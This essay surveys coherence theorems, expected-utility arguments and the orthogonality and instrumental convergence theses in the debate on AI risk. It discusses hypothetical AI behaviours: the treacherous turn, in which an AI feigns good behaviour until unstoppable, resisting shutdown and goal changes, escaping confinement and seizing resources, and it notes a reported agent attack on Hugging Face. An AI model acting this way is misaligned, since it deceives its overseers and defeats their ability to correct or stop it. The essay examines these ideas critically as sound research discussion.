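The player in this game loses her pennies because she considers one choice at a time. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that a player who knows she will want A after noon can leave the switch alone. She keeps both pennies but ends up with 2A when she would have preferred 2B. Alternatively, she can pay one penny for B and commit to leaving the switch there. She then gets the gamble she wanted at noon, but if the die shows 34 or less, she has to stick with it even though she would now rather have the certain $24,000.

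In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Armstrong called independence the most controversial of the four axioms and the other three "very solid". He replaced independence with the weaker condition that a gamble whose results all lie very close to one value is about as good as getting that value for certain. He argued that an agent meeting this condition will behave roughly like an expected-utility maximiser when it combines many reasonable gambles.

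Suppose, for example, that an agent values a gamble at its average payout minus its standard deviation, a measure of how much the payout varies. A bet that gains $2.50 or loses $1 with equal probability has an average of $0.75 and a standard deviation of $1.75, so the agent values it at −$1 and refuses. Fifty such independent bets have an average of $37.50 and a standard deviation of about $12.37, so the agent values the package at about $25 and accepts. The chance that the whole package loses money is about one in 770.

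The result is much less reassuring about a single decision with enormous stakes, because there is nothing to average it with. The confined AI in Salamon's example decides only once whether to attempt an escape. An AI that dislikes spread in outcomes might behave like a maximiser in thousands of small decisions and still refuse to gamble on an escape.

In another post that year, Armstrong concluded that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some departures harm the agent even when nobody is exploiting them. The agent that subtracts the standard deviation from the average would turn down a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of $100, because the average is $1 and the standard deviation is about $9.95. Taking the ticket cannot lose the agent money, so refusing it is a dominated strategy.

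More recently, *On The Independence Axiom* argued that an agent can give up independence without becoming exploitable. The post draws partly on ergodicity economics, which judges a gamble by how wealth grows over time. Suppose a gamble raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. The average result is a 5% gain, but one win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she had, and repeating the gamble will almost certainly ruin her. This is a good reason to refuse it, but an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would also refuse, so the example alone does not count against independence.

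The post also draws on updateless decision theory, a proposal developed on LessWrong in which an agent carries out the plan it would have chosen in advance. The player who commits to B does this. Yudkowsky's pump therefore works against agents that violate independence and choose again at every step.

### From advice to people to predictions about machines

Yudkowsky's 2008 lesson was about how people should think. *Zut Allais!*, which he posted the next day, is tagged "Heuristics & Biases" on LessWrong. The reader who didn't mind losing two cents disagreed with him about the standard for good thinking, and the loss alone could not show that the reader was wrong.

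In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky applied such lessons to machine intelligence. He accepted that a very capable machine might still make circular choices when avoiding them took too much computation. But he thought people would be unable to spot these choices, because people would be even worse at the calculation. It might therefore make sense for people to treat the machine as if its preferences were coherent.

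This is a modest claim about how a machine would look to less capable observers. The machine could still have inconsistencies, as long as people cannot find them. The claim also depends on the machine being better than people at finding inconsistencies in its own behaviour, which is a different skill from physics or programming.

The essay starts from trade-offs such as the one between lives and money. Suppose a hospital buys a $1 million machine that will save one life and turns down a $100,000 programme that would save two. Funding the programme instead would save one more life and cost $900,000 less. A hospital that wants to avoid all such mistakes has to act as if it puts roughly the same price on a life in every department.

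This is a strong argument for consistency, but it may not determine a single price per life. If the hospital funds every programme that costs less than $300,000 per life and none that costs more than $500,000, and no available programme falls in between, its decisions fit any price in that range. Yudkowsky was impatient with objections of this kind. He thought people would appreciate the idea only after working through many examples and finding the waste in each pattern of choices that expected utility could not describe.

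Bales states the argument about machines as follows. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it with less of something it values. An AI with sufficiently general abilities would not let itself be exploited this way, so we should expect it to behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

An AI that could be exploited loses money to a pump only if somebody finds the right trades and offers them. Until then, its inconsistency may cost it nothing. Many people have made the Allais choices in experiments, but the experimenters did not then charge them to move a switch back and forth. Bales does not think the argument succeeds. Its main difficulty is the claim that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is exploitable.

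### What the cited theorems establish

Yudkowsky wrote that many theorems support expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable support. He admitted that he knew less than 5% of their variants. He also distinguished his own demonstrations from the formal results, such as Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem. The results most often cited in support of expected utility differ considerably in their assumptions and conclusions.

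| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities; preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The preferences fit expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences among acts that satisfy a longer list of axioms, including completeness | The preferences fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from them | No |
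| Dutch books | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | It is open to a certain loss if those degrees break the laws of probability, or if it revises them in the wrong way | Yes, but only as a test of beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | They behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over what each action leads to in each situation | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

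The complete class theorem comes closest to what Omohundro and Yudkowsky needed. Suppose an agent must choose among three plans without knowing whether it will rain. Plan A scores 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, Plan B scores the reverse, and Plan C scores 4 either way. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average score of 5 in either weather, so it dominates C. C is also never the best plan for an expected-utility maximiser, because if the probability of rain is $p$, A has an expected score of $10(1-p)$ and B has $10p$, and one of these is always at least 5.

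An agent that avoids dominated plans therefore acts as if it had assigned a probability to rain. The calculation takes the scores as given, though not the probability. It assumes that the agent can already rank every result finely enough to put a number on it.

The number of theorems is a poor measure of the support for expected utility. Cox's theorem and the Dutch books concern what an agent believes, and an agent could have perfect probabilities but incoherent preferences. The other three concern preferences, but they all assume completeness, so none of them shows that an AI with incomplete preferences would maximise expected utility.

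### The axiom that nobody had derived

In the post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argued that people working on AI safety had been citing coherence theorems for about fifteen years without checking what they established. He found that none of the results they cited proves that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

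Thornley argued that indifference is only one of two ways an agent can lack a preference between X and Y, and that we can distinguish the two by slightly improving one of the options. Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument because an agent offered X or Y has to do something, and if it has no preference, we might call it indifferent.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten $1 notes. If someone adds a note to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, the agent may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness.

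No utility function can represent the gap. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. A utility function would have to give B the same number as both A and A-minus, yet give A a higher number than A-minus.

Omohundro's 2007 appendix has this gap. He claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". His argument shows that an agent that wants to avoid waste should not have circular preferences, but he took it to show that the agent must be able to rank everything in a single order. The preferences over A, A-minus and B are a counterexample, because they contain no loop but do not form a single order.

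An engineer could fill the gap by ranking the album above both versions of the egg, below both, or between them. Avoiding waste does not favour any of these rankings, just as it does not favour any of the possible repairs to the circular preferences over three cities.

Thornley found another problem in the part of the appendix on risk. Omohundro described his argument there as a simpler variant of one that the economist Jerry Green had published in 1987. But Green had assumed all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence, and said that his paper gave only qualified support for independence. Omohundro had also left out continuity.

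Armstrong had counted completeness among the solid axioms in 2009, when independence seemed the axiom worth arguing about. If Thornley is right, completeness matters more for predictions about AI, because money-pump arguments for the other axioms often assume it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most careful money-pump defence of the axioms. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

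### How an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump

The money pump for completeness uses the same three options. The agent knows in advance that it can take A now or move on to a second choice between A-minus and B. It has no preference between A and B, so it may move on. It also has no preference between A-minus and B, so it may then take A-minus. It would end up with the egg but not the dollar, when it could have had both.

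This pump is weaker than the one that uses circular preferences, because the agent's preferences never require it to take the loss. At the second choice it could just as well take B, which it does not consider worse than A. It can avoid the loss by following Thornley's policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it will then take B rather than A-minus.

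Thornley shows that such a policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which choices are coming, can work out what it would do at each, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X and now faces Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options are then worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X when it was available.

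The player who commits to B in Yudkowsky's game avoids paying the second penny only by keeping a gamble when she would rather have the certain money. An agent with a preferential gap never has to act against a preference, so it has even less reason to get rid of the gap.

The policy does require memory. An AI that cannot recall turning down the egg plus the dollar may later accept the egg alone. Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's lack of knowledge rather than its preferences. That is fair as a judgement about rationality, but an engineer predicting a forgetful system's behaviour still has to expect the loss. Such a system might avoid it by acquiring either complete preferences or a better memory.

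Under this policy, an agent that has turned down A always picks B over A-minus, as if it preferred B, but an agent that starts at the second choice might pick either. A utility function over the three outcomes cannot describe this, but one over whole histories can, because it can treat "the egg, after refusing the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome.

### What counts as a coherence theorem

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticised these arguments in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected to Thornley's title in the comments. Thornley had written that theorems, unlike money-pump arguments, need no substantive assumptions. Shah answered that theorems usually take the form "suppose X, then Y", and that X is an assumption. He proved a small coherence theorem to make the point.

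He imagined an agent that, for any two possible worlds, has a price it would pay to move from one to the other. A negative price means the agent would have to be paid to move. Suppose the agent never pays more than it receives over a series of moves that returns it to its starting point. Then, if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. For example, if it would pay $2 for the first move and $3 for the second, it must ask for at least $5 for the third, because otherwise someone could profit by taking it through all three moves.

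Shah pointed out that his theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. An agent with a preferential gap might have no such price. He thought that any English summary of a theorem leaves out such assumptions, and that readers shouldn't treat the omission as an error.

Thornley accepted the proof but denied that it was the theorem he had been looking for. It shows that an agent which can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences, but not that the agent maximises expected utility. He also defended his use of "theorem". Nobody can conclude from "suppose James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" that James is unmarried without knowing that he is a bachelor. Similarly, nobody can conclude from the complete class theorem that an AI will maximise expected utility without knowing that its preferences are complete.

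By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed on nearly everything except how serious the mistake had been. Both accepted that no theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. They also accepted that an argument for AI risk needs a reason to expect AI systems to have goals, and that plausible reasons exist outside the theorems. Shah thought critics, including himself, had already made the point by saying that coherence arguments cannot show that an agent must have preferences at all, while Thornley thought the false claim about the theorems still needed correcting.

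Shah is right that "there are no coherence theorems" is true only on a narrow definition. But that definition reflects a claim Omohundro had made to readers, that only vulnerabilities could stop a system's preferences from fitting expected utility, and Thornley's example refutes that claim. Leaving out completeness is harmless in a summary for people who take it for granted, but a prediction about machines of unknown design has to establish, among other things, that their preferences will be complete.

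### Why fitting some utility function may mean nothing

Shah's own criticism in 2018 was different, and it would apply even if an AI's preferences were complete. He gave a recipe for turning any behaviour into the maximisation of a utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent's program would take action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

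The agent scores 1 at every step for doing whatever it was going to do, so over twenty steps it scores 20, and any other behaviour scores less. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator is therefore a perfect maximiser. Armstrong and his co-authors had made the same point in 2012, and economists had formalised it earlier. Zambrano (2005) showed that any sequence of actions is consistent with maximising expected utility if the observer knows nothing about the person's payoffs or beliefs.

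One reader worried that the twitching robot could still be dangerous, because it might seize resources to keep itself twitching. Shah agreed that an agent trying to maximise its twitching might do this. But the robot is not trying to do anything, and if it breaks down, it stops. The utility function describes the robot's behaviour without causing it. So even a proof that an AI will maximise some utility function would give us no reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

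Shah suggested thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs, and describing an arbitrary chooser might take a separate entry for each. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, 1,000 utilities are enough, and they also describe its choices among all the lotteries. The twitching robot's utility function is no more compact than its program, because writing it down requires listing what the robot would do after every possible history, which is the same as writing down the program.

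Zambrano's result also suggests that knowing something about the payoffs would make the hypothesis informative. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting where an agent moves through a series of states and cares only about which state it ends in.

This restriction excludes some behaviour. Suppose an agent can reach either state X or state Y from two starting points, but always steers to X from one and to Y from the other. Like Roko's program that switched between two states, it can be maximising something under this restriction only if it values X and Y equally. If it values all final states equally, every possible behaviour is optimal, and the description again rules out no behaviour. So the restriction must also require the agent to value some final states more than others.

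Under both conditions, some possible agents are not maximising anything. But the conditions are assumptions, and a safety researcher wants to know whether a real AI does care mainly about outcomes. Many people also care about how outcomes come about. Someone who values keeping her promises may accept a worse outcome to avoid breaking one.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021) also argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts took a position between the two in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* It granted that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour, but still expected agents to face some pressure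 to become more coherent.

This kind of pressure only affects an AI that already has goals. One reader of Shah's post suggested that if an AI pursues goals in part of its behaviour, that part will tend to get rid of the rest. An AI that mostly plans deliveries but sometimes drives in circles would notice that the circles delay its deliveries, and would stop. Shah thought this seemed right, but said that proving it would require assumptions about the rest of the AI. A robot that only twitches has no goal that the twitching could interfere with, so it has no reason to stop.

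### Training as the missing premise

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied to Shah's objection in a comment under the 2018 post. He argued from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to high scores. If the score depends on results, going round in circles lowers it. He thought the same was true of animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires because ancestors that wasted energy did worse.

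Yudkowsky's answer to the triviality objection is that utility functions that favour wasteful behaviour are possible, but training removes them. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every move. A direct route of four moves scores 6, and making a three-move loop first lowers the score to 3, so training will favour the direct route. Shah's recipe can still produce a utility function that ranks the loop highest, but a robot that followed that function would score badly in training, and training would change the robot.

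He cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that agents with arbitrary, circular preferences would have been too disorganised to break in. The attack is good evidence that trained systems can pursue a result through many steps without undoing their own work. It is much weaker evidence that they have a complete ranking of outcomes, because breaking into a computer system requires only that an agent keep preferring success to failure for long enough.

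Another commenter separated Yudkowsky's claim that the AI cares about outcomes from his claim that a highly capable AI which cares about outcomes will behave in the ways that safety writers fear. In this commenter's view, coherence arguments support only the second claim, and Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume the first. The appeal to training gives a reason for the first claim, since developers do reward systems for results. The commenter expected future AIs to care almost entirely about outcomes.

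To show why the first part matters, the commenter imagined a class of unruly teenagers trading on a pretend stock market. They want the prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666, and none of them cares about ending up with the most pretend money. They leave easy profits untaken, but they aren't failing at anything they care about. Someone replied that such traders soon run out of money, and then anyone who does trade for profit controls the prices. This is a reasonable answer if someone in the class trades for profit and the teacher doesn't hand out more money.

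The appeal to training also applies to completeness. A numerical score ranks every pair of results, so training on it discourages preferential gaps as well as loops. If the delivery robot has no preference between a four-move route and a five-move one, it will sometimes take the longer route and lose a point. Thornley's policy would not prevent this loss, because it keeps an agent from ending up with something worse by the agent's own standards, and the longer route is worse by the trainer's standards.

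Yudkowsky's argument from training is considerably stronger than the argument from theorems, because it gives a cause that could produce consistent preferences and applies to systems that people build. But training only favours consistency in choices that affect the score. If leaving a parcel at the door and leaving it with a neighbour both earn 10 points, a robot can choose between them at random without losing any points. Training also doesn't score the robot on a choice that never comes up, such as whether to let someone switch it off after its last delivery. Its behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises from the choices that training did score.

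## Paperclips and arbitrary goals: how Bostrom and others used the model

Safety writers had relied on utility functions for more than a decade before critics looked closely at the theorems behind them. Utility functions were attractive partly because they made two ideas easy to state. One is that an AI of any ability could have any goal. The other is that most goals would lead an AI to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.

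The formula for expected utility makes the first idea look obvious, because an agent's beliefs and values are separate terms. Suppose an AI predicts that plan A would produce 50 hospital beds and 10 paperclips, while plan B would produce 5 beds and 1,000 paperclips. If its utility is the number of beds, it picks A. If a programmer replaces beds with paperclips in the utility function, it picks B, using the same predictions and search method.

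The swap is this easy only because the AI is an explicit maximiser. An as-if maximiser may have no stored function to edit.

### The paperclip example from 2003 to 2014

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first uses paperclips to show that an AI need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he uses paperclips to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system, and the AI turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

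The paper does not mention utility functions. Bostrom used Yudkowsky's word "supergoal", cited *Creating Friendly AI*, and made much the same argument as Yudkowsky that an AI would keep its goal. Bostrom thought the argument might not apply to people, who may have no top goal, but that it does apply to an AI with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He considered this a good reason to build an AI that way, since a friendly AI would then stay friendly, but the same structure would also keep a paperclip-making AI making paperclips.

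*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives making paperclips, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi as examples of goals an AI could have. Bostrom thought it would be easier to give an AI goals like these than human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, because a program that calculates pi takes only a few lines. It is less clear for a network trained on human writing, because nobody writes down either kind of goal when training it.

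In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the paperclip maker one of his running examples, now as part of a larger argument that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence might be existential catastrophe. He claimed to see only the outlines of such an argument. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with unfriendly goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and pursues its real goals once nobody can stop it.

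If friendly and unfriendly AIs would behave equally well while weak, good behaviour at that stage is no evidence of friendliness. Someone who is 50% confident that an AI is friendly should still be 50% confident after a year without incident. The philosopher John Danaher pointed out that, by the same reasoning, an existing system could already be hiding its abilities. But an AI can hide its goals only if it has worked out that it should and can do so convincingly. A less capable AI might reveal its goals before then, in which case a year of good behaviour would be some evidence of friendliness.

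### What the 2012 paper requires

In 2012 Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give an AI the goal they chose. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

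Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that achieving certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different final goals and in many situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The list overlaps with Omohundro's drives, but Bostrom disliked the word "drive". He noted that people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them achieve most of their goals.

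Neither thesis requires expected-utility maximisation. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and an agent can have a great deal of this skill and still violate the axioms of expected-utility theory.

One of Bostrom's examples shows how little consistency he required of an intelligent agent. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who doesn't care about future pain if it will fall on a Tuesday, but who minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. Bostrom thought such an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality, and therefore great intelligence. Yet on Monday the man would pay a penny to exchange a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another penny to change back, losing two pennies in the same way as the player in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais problem.

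Bostrom also denied that an agent has a strong general reason to remove its inconsistencies. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never expects to meet one, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent and may even gain, because consistency takes effort. He was discussing beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to circular preferences that nobody exploits. Omohundro's prediction that self-improving AIs would become maximisers depended on the opposite premise.

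Expected utility appears in the details of the paper. For example, Bostrom wrote that an agent short of storage might delete part of its "utility function". The model matters most in a footnote about an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. He described this agent as "expected-utility-maximizing" and argued that it could still want unlimited resources. After making the paperclips, it could keep using more resources to check again and again that it had counted them correctly.

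Suppose success is worth 1 to this agent, and it starts with a 0.1% chance of having made a mistake. Each check finds and corrects 90% of any remaining mistakes. The first check is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If checking has no downside, the agent never stops. If each check uses resources worth 0.00001 to the agent, it stops after two. The footnote's argument therefore works only if the agent takes every gain, however small, and has no better use for the resources.

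### The genie that follows instructions exactly

The paperclip maker has a goal that nobody would choose on purpose. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that goals that sound good could turn out just as badly. They imagined a genie that will return in fifty years and ask for a set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told. The genie is powerful enough to use methods that nobody expected, and it follows the principles to the letter.

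If the genie has to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best experience. If it has to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If it has to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground.

The last case is subtler because it depends on human irrationality. Muehlhauser and Helm cited Allais as evidence that human preferences are incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all. People's desires also conflict with one another. A machine could avoid both problems by changing people's desires, which might be easier than building a world that suits everybody.

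The danger in these examples comes mostly from maximisation. A machine that pursued pleasure competently but not relentlessly might run good restaurants and cure painful diseases. It would arrive at the tiny minds only if it searched for the arrangement of matter with the highest score. That search is dangerous when the function is simple, because the highest-scoring world can lack almost everything the function leaves out.

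In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm explained that they meant "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility function" that values states of the world, for which they cited Dewey. They did not mean "today's reinforcement learning agents", which aimed only to maximise expected reward, might seize control of their own reward signal, and might never become superintelligent because they had no model of themselves. Their examples therefore concern a design that they expected or feared, and give little evidence of how likely anyone was to build it.

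Another of their footnotes quotes a warning that applies to any capable system that acts on instructions, whether or not it has this design. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that people who let a servant choose the means expose themselves to accidents, and that their own goals are ambiguous anyway.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that an advanced AI would take instructions so literally. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. The model refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

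Thorstad's example is good evidence that a machine can understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. But the genie could fail even if it understood. If its utility function counts only pleasure, it could know that people wanted something else and have no reason to act on that knowledge. The model's answer is also only a description of what it would do, and its actions could differ. Still, the example makes it harder to assume that designers will have to write a short formula for everything they want.

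### Häggström's examination of the framework

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström tested the two theses against four kinds of objection. The paper appeared in a 2019 issue of *Foresight*.

The first kind concerns goals that refer to the agent itself, such as the desire to be stupid. A second comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who doubted that a goal would stay well defined as an AI learned more physics. People can recognise a paperclip, but an AI that describes the world as particles needs a rule for which arrangements of them count as a paperclip. Defining a utility function over outcomes presupposes such rules.

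The third objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover moral truths and be motivated to act on them. Bostrom had answered in 2012 that an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. According to Häggström (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later argued that the case for existential risk needs general intelligence in one premise but only this instrumental kind of intelligence in the other. An AI with general intelligence could ask whether making paperclips is worthwhile. But asking would change its behaviour only if the AI gave weight to the answer, and the orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that gives it none.

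The fourth objection is that human motives are messy. People are intelligent agents, but they often have no clear final goal, and their aims conflict. This objection bears most directly on the utility function, while the others mainly concern which final goals an intelligent agent can have or keep.

Häggström judged the objections "far from conclusive" but thought they called for caution. He regarded the framework as the only one available for predicting an AI's goals, and treated its predictions as describing what might plausibly happen rather than what will. This is close to using the rational agent as a simplified model, although the lack of an alternative doesn't make a model's predictions accurate.

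Häggström and two co-authors later used the framework's own reasoning against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in a paper he announced in Häggström (2020), *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*. They argued that an AI might change its utility function to make its promises or threats more credible. If many AIs had to bargain with one another, they might all end up with nearly the same function, the one that influences others most effectively. Their goals would then depend partly on their intelligence. Häggström and his co-authors added that none of this weakened the arguments about the risks of AI.

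### Which conclusions need a maximiser

Bostrom's argument about self-preservation depends on very little of the expected-utility model. An agent with a goal about the future has a reason to keep existing if it can do more for that goal by doing so. For example, an agent that always chooses the action with the least bad worst case violates the continuity axiom, but it will still avoid shutdown if shutdown is the worst thing that could happen to its goal. The argument does assume that the agent plans ahead and treats shutdown as something its actions can affect.

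Limiting an agent's goal weakens its reason to avoid shutdown only if the limit brings its work to an end. A robot that wants a parcel to arrive by noon has no reason to care about being shut down at one o'clock. An agent that wants 32 paperclips has a limit on quantity but no deadline, so it could always use more time.

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason to avoid shutdown, depending on which options it has no preference between. Suppose a robot prefers delivering ten parcels to delivering nine, but has no preference between shutdown and any number of deliveries. Blocking the off switch would leave it time to deliver only nine. It does not prefer nine deliveries to shutdown, so it has no reason to block the switch, though it might do so anyway because it doesn't prefer shutdown either. If the robot's only missing preference is between two delivery districts, it has as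 much reason to avoid shutdown as any other robot.

Goal preservation requires a stronger assumption than skill at choosing means. The agent must judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because doing so is not a failure to take the means to any goal it still has. That may be right about rationality, but a planner that compares the consequences of its options will predict that the change would hurt its present goal. Whether an AI preserves its goals depends on whether it makes this comparison.

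An agent may decide to let its goal change. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent with two buttons whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want to press right, and pressing right makes it want to press left. It can keep its original goal only by never pressing left. If it follows its changing desires, it will press left 50 times in 100 presses.

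A robot whose goal ends at noon has no reason to mind being given a new goal for the afternoon. An agent with gaps in its preferences would also find some changes to its goals acceptable. For example, an AI that has no preference between teaching more people to read and helping more people live to sixty has no reason to stop engineers from making it care only about reading, though it would still have a reason to stop them from making it care only about paperclips.

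The argument about resource acquisition depends most on the assumption of maximisation. A competent agent will gather what it needs, but Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence without rivals could want an unlimited amount. He argued that with self-replicating space probes, each further gain would require very few resources, so even a small benefit would justify it. An AI that cared about a single planet could use the rest of the universe to defend it. Heavy discounting of the future would not necessarily stop the expansion, because the AI would discount the resources needed for a later probe as much as the benefit.

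All of this assumes that the agent acts on small gains. An exact maximiser with a bounded goal may continue for a one-in-a-billion improvement, whereas an agent that ignores such improvements will stop. An agent with incomplete preferences would want resources that come with no drawback, such as the metal in a deserted asteroid. But it might have no preference between more computers with fewer forests and fewer computers with more forests. In that case, we cannot predict its choice from the usefulness of computers.

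### What follows from decision theory alone

Gallow granted Bostrom's assumption that the agent is a maximiser and asked what could be predicted about it. He first separated two claims within the instrumental convergence thesis, that resources are useful to an agent and that the agent will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, for example, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail.

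*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from Yudkowsky's institute, claims that nearly all goals "can be better met with more resources" and concludes that superintelligent agents would by default have incentives to acquire the resources people are using. A defender could reply that acquiring them would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know its desires, and under the orthogonality thesis we shouldn't assume that. For instance, an AI that wanted to leave other planets untouched would see a large downside to mining them, even if the probes took few resources to build.

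Gallow represented an agent's desires by a function that gives every possible world a number, and supposed it was chosen at random. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many such functions favour each, so the question is whether random desires favour some kinds of action more often than others.

He found three such biases, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose world X, world Y or a coin toss between them. The toss's expected utility is the average of theirs, so it is never better than both. This bias depends on the agent maximising expected utility, because an agent that violates the independence axiom could prefer the toss to either world.

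Another bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose one action leads to world X, while a second lets the agent choose between Y and Z. If the agent's desires are random, each world has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite, so the second action is best two-thirds of the time. If the second action led to a choice among 99 worlds, it would be best 99% of the time. Staying in operation or gaining resources often brings more choices, but not always, and Gallow found no general bias towards either. The third bias is towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had expected.

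Gallow concluded that these biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to the convergence thesis, but suggests that the thesis will predict behaviour better if AIs can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If an action let an agent choose among almost all possible worlds, taking it would be like having the choice among 99 worlds, and few random desires would favour rejecting it.

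Thorstad adds that an agent may want power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An expected-utility maximiser could behave the same way if its utility function included those things. If it valued the money at 10 and the harm at −50, the robbery would have a total utility of −40, so it wouldn't rob the bank. His objection therefore counts more against the assumption that an agent has simple goals than against the assumption that it maximises expected utility.

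Random desires are also an unlikely result of training. Gallow assumed them for the sake of argument, but remarked that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the other things it could want. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis, in which capability and goal-directedness may make self-preservation or resource acquisition useful under some conditions. Whether a particular AI meets those conditions depends on how people trained it and where they use it.

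## Proposals for AI motivation without a utility function

The expected-utility formula separates an agent's beliefs from its values, so a programmer can change the goal from hospital beds to paperclips and leave everything else alone. Some people trying to build general AI in the 2000s doubted that beliefs and values could be separated so cleanly in a working mind. They argued about it with Yudkowsky and others on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and later on LessWrong.

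### Goal systems and the weather

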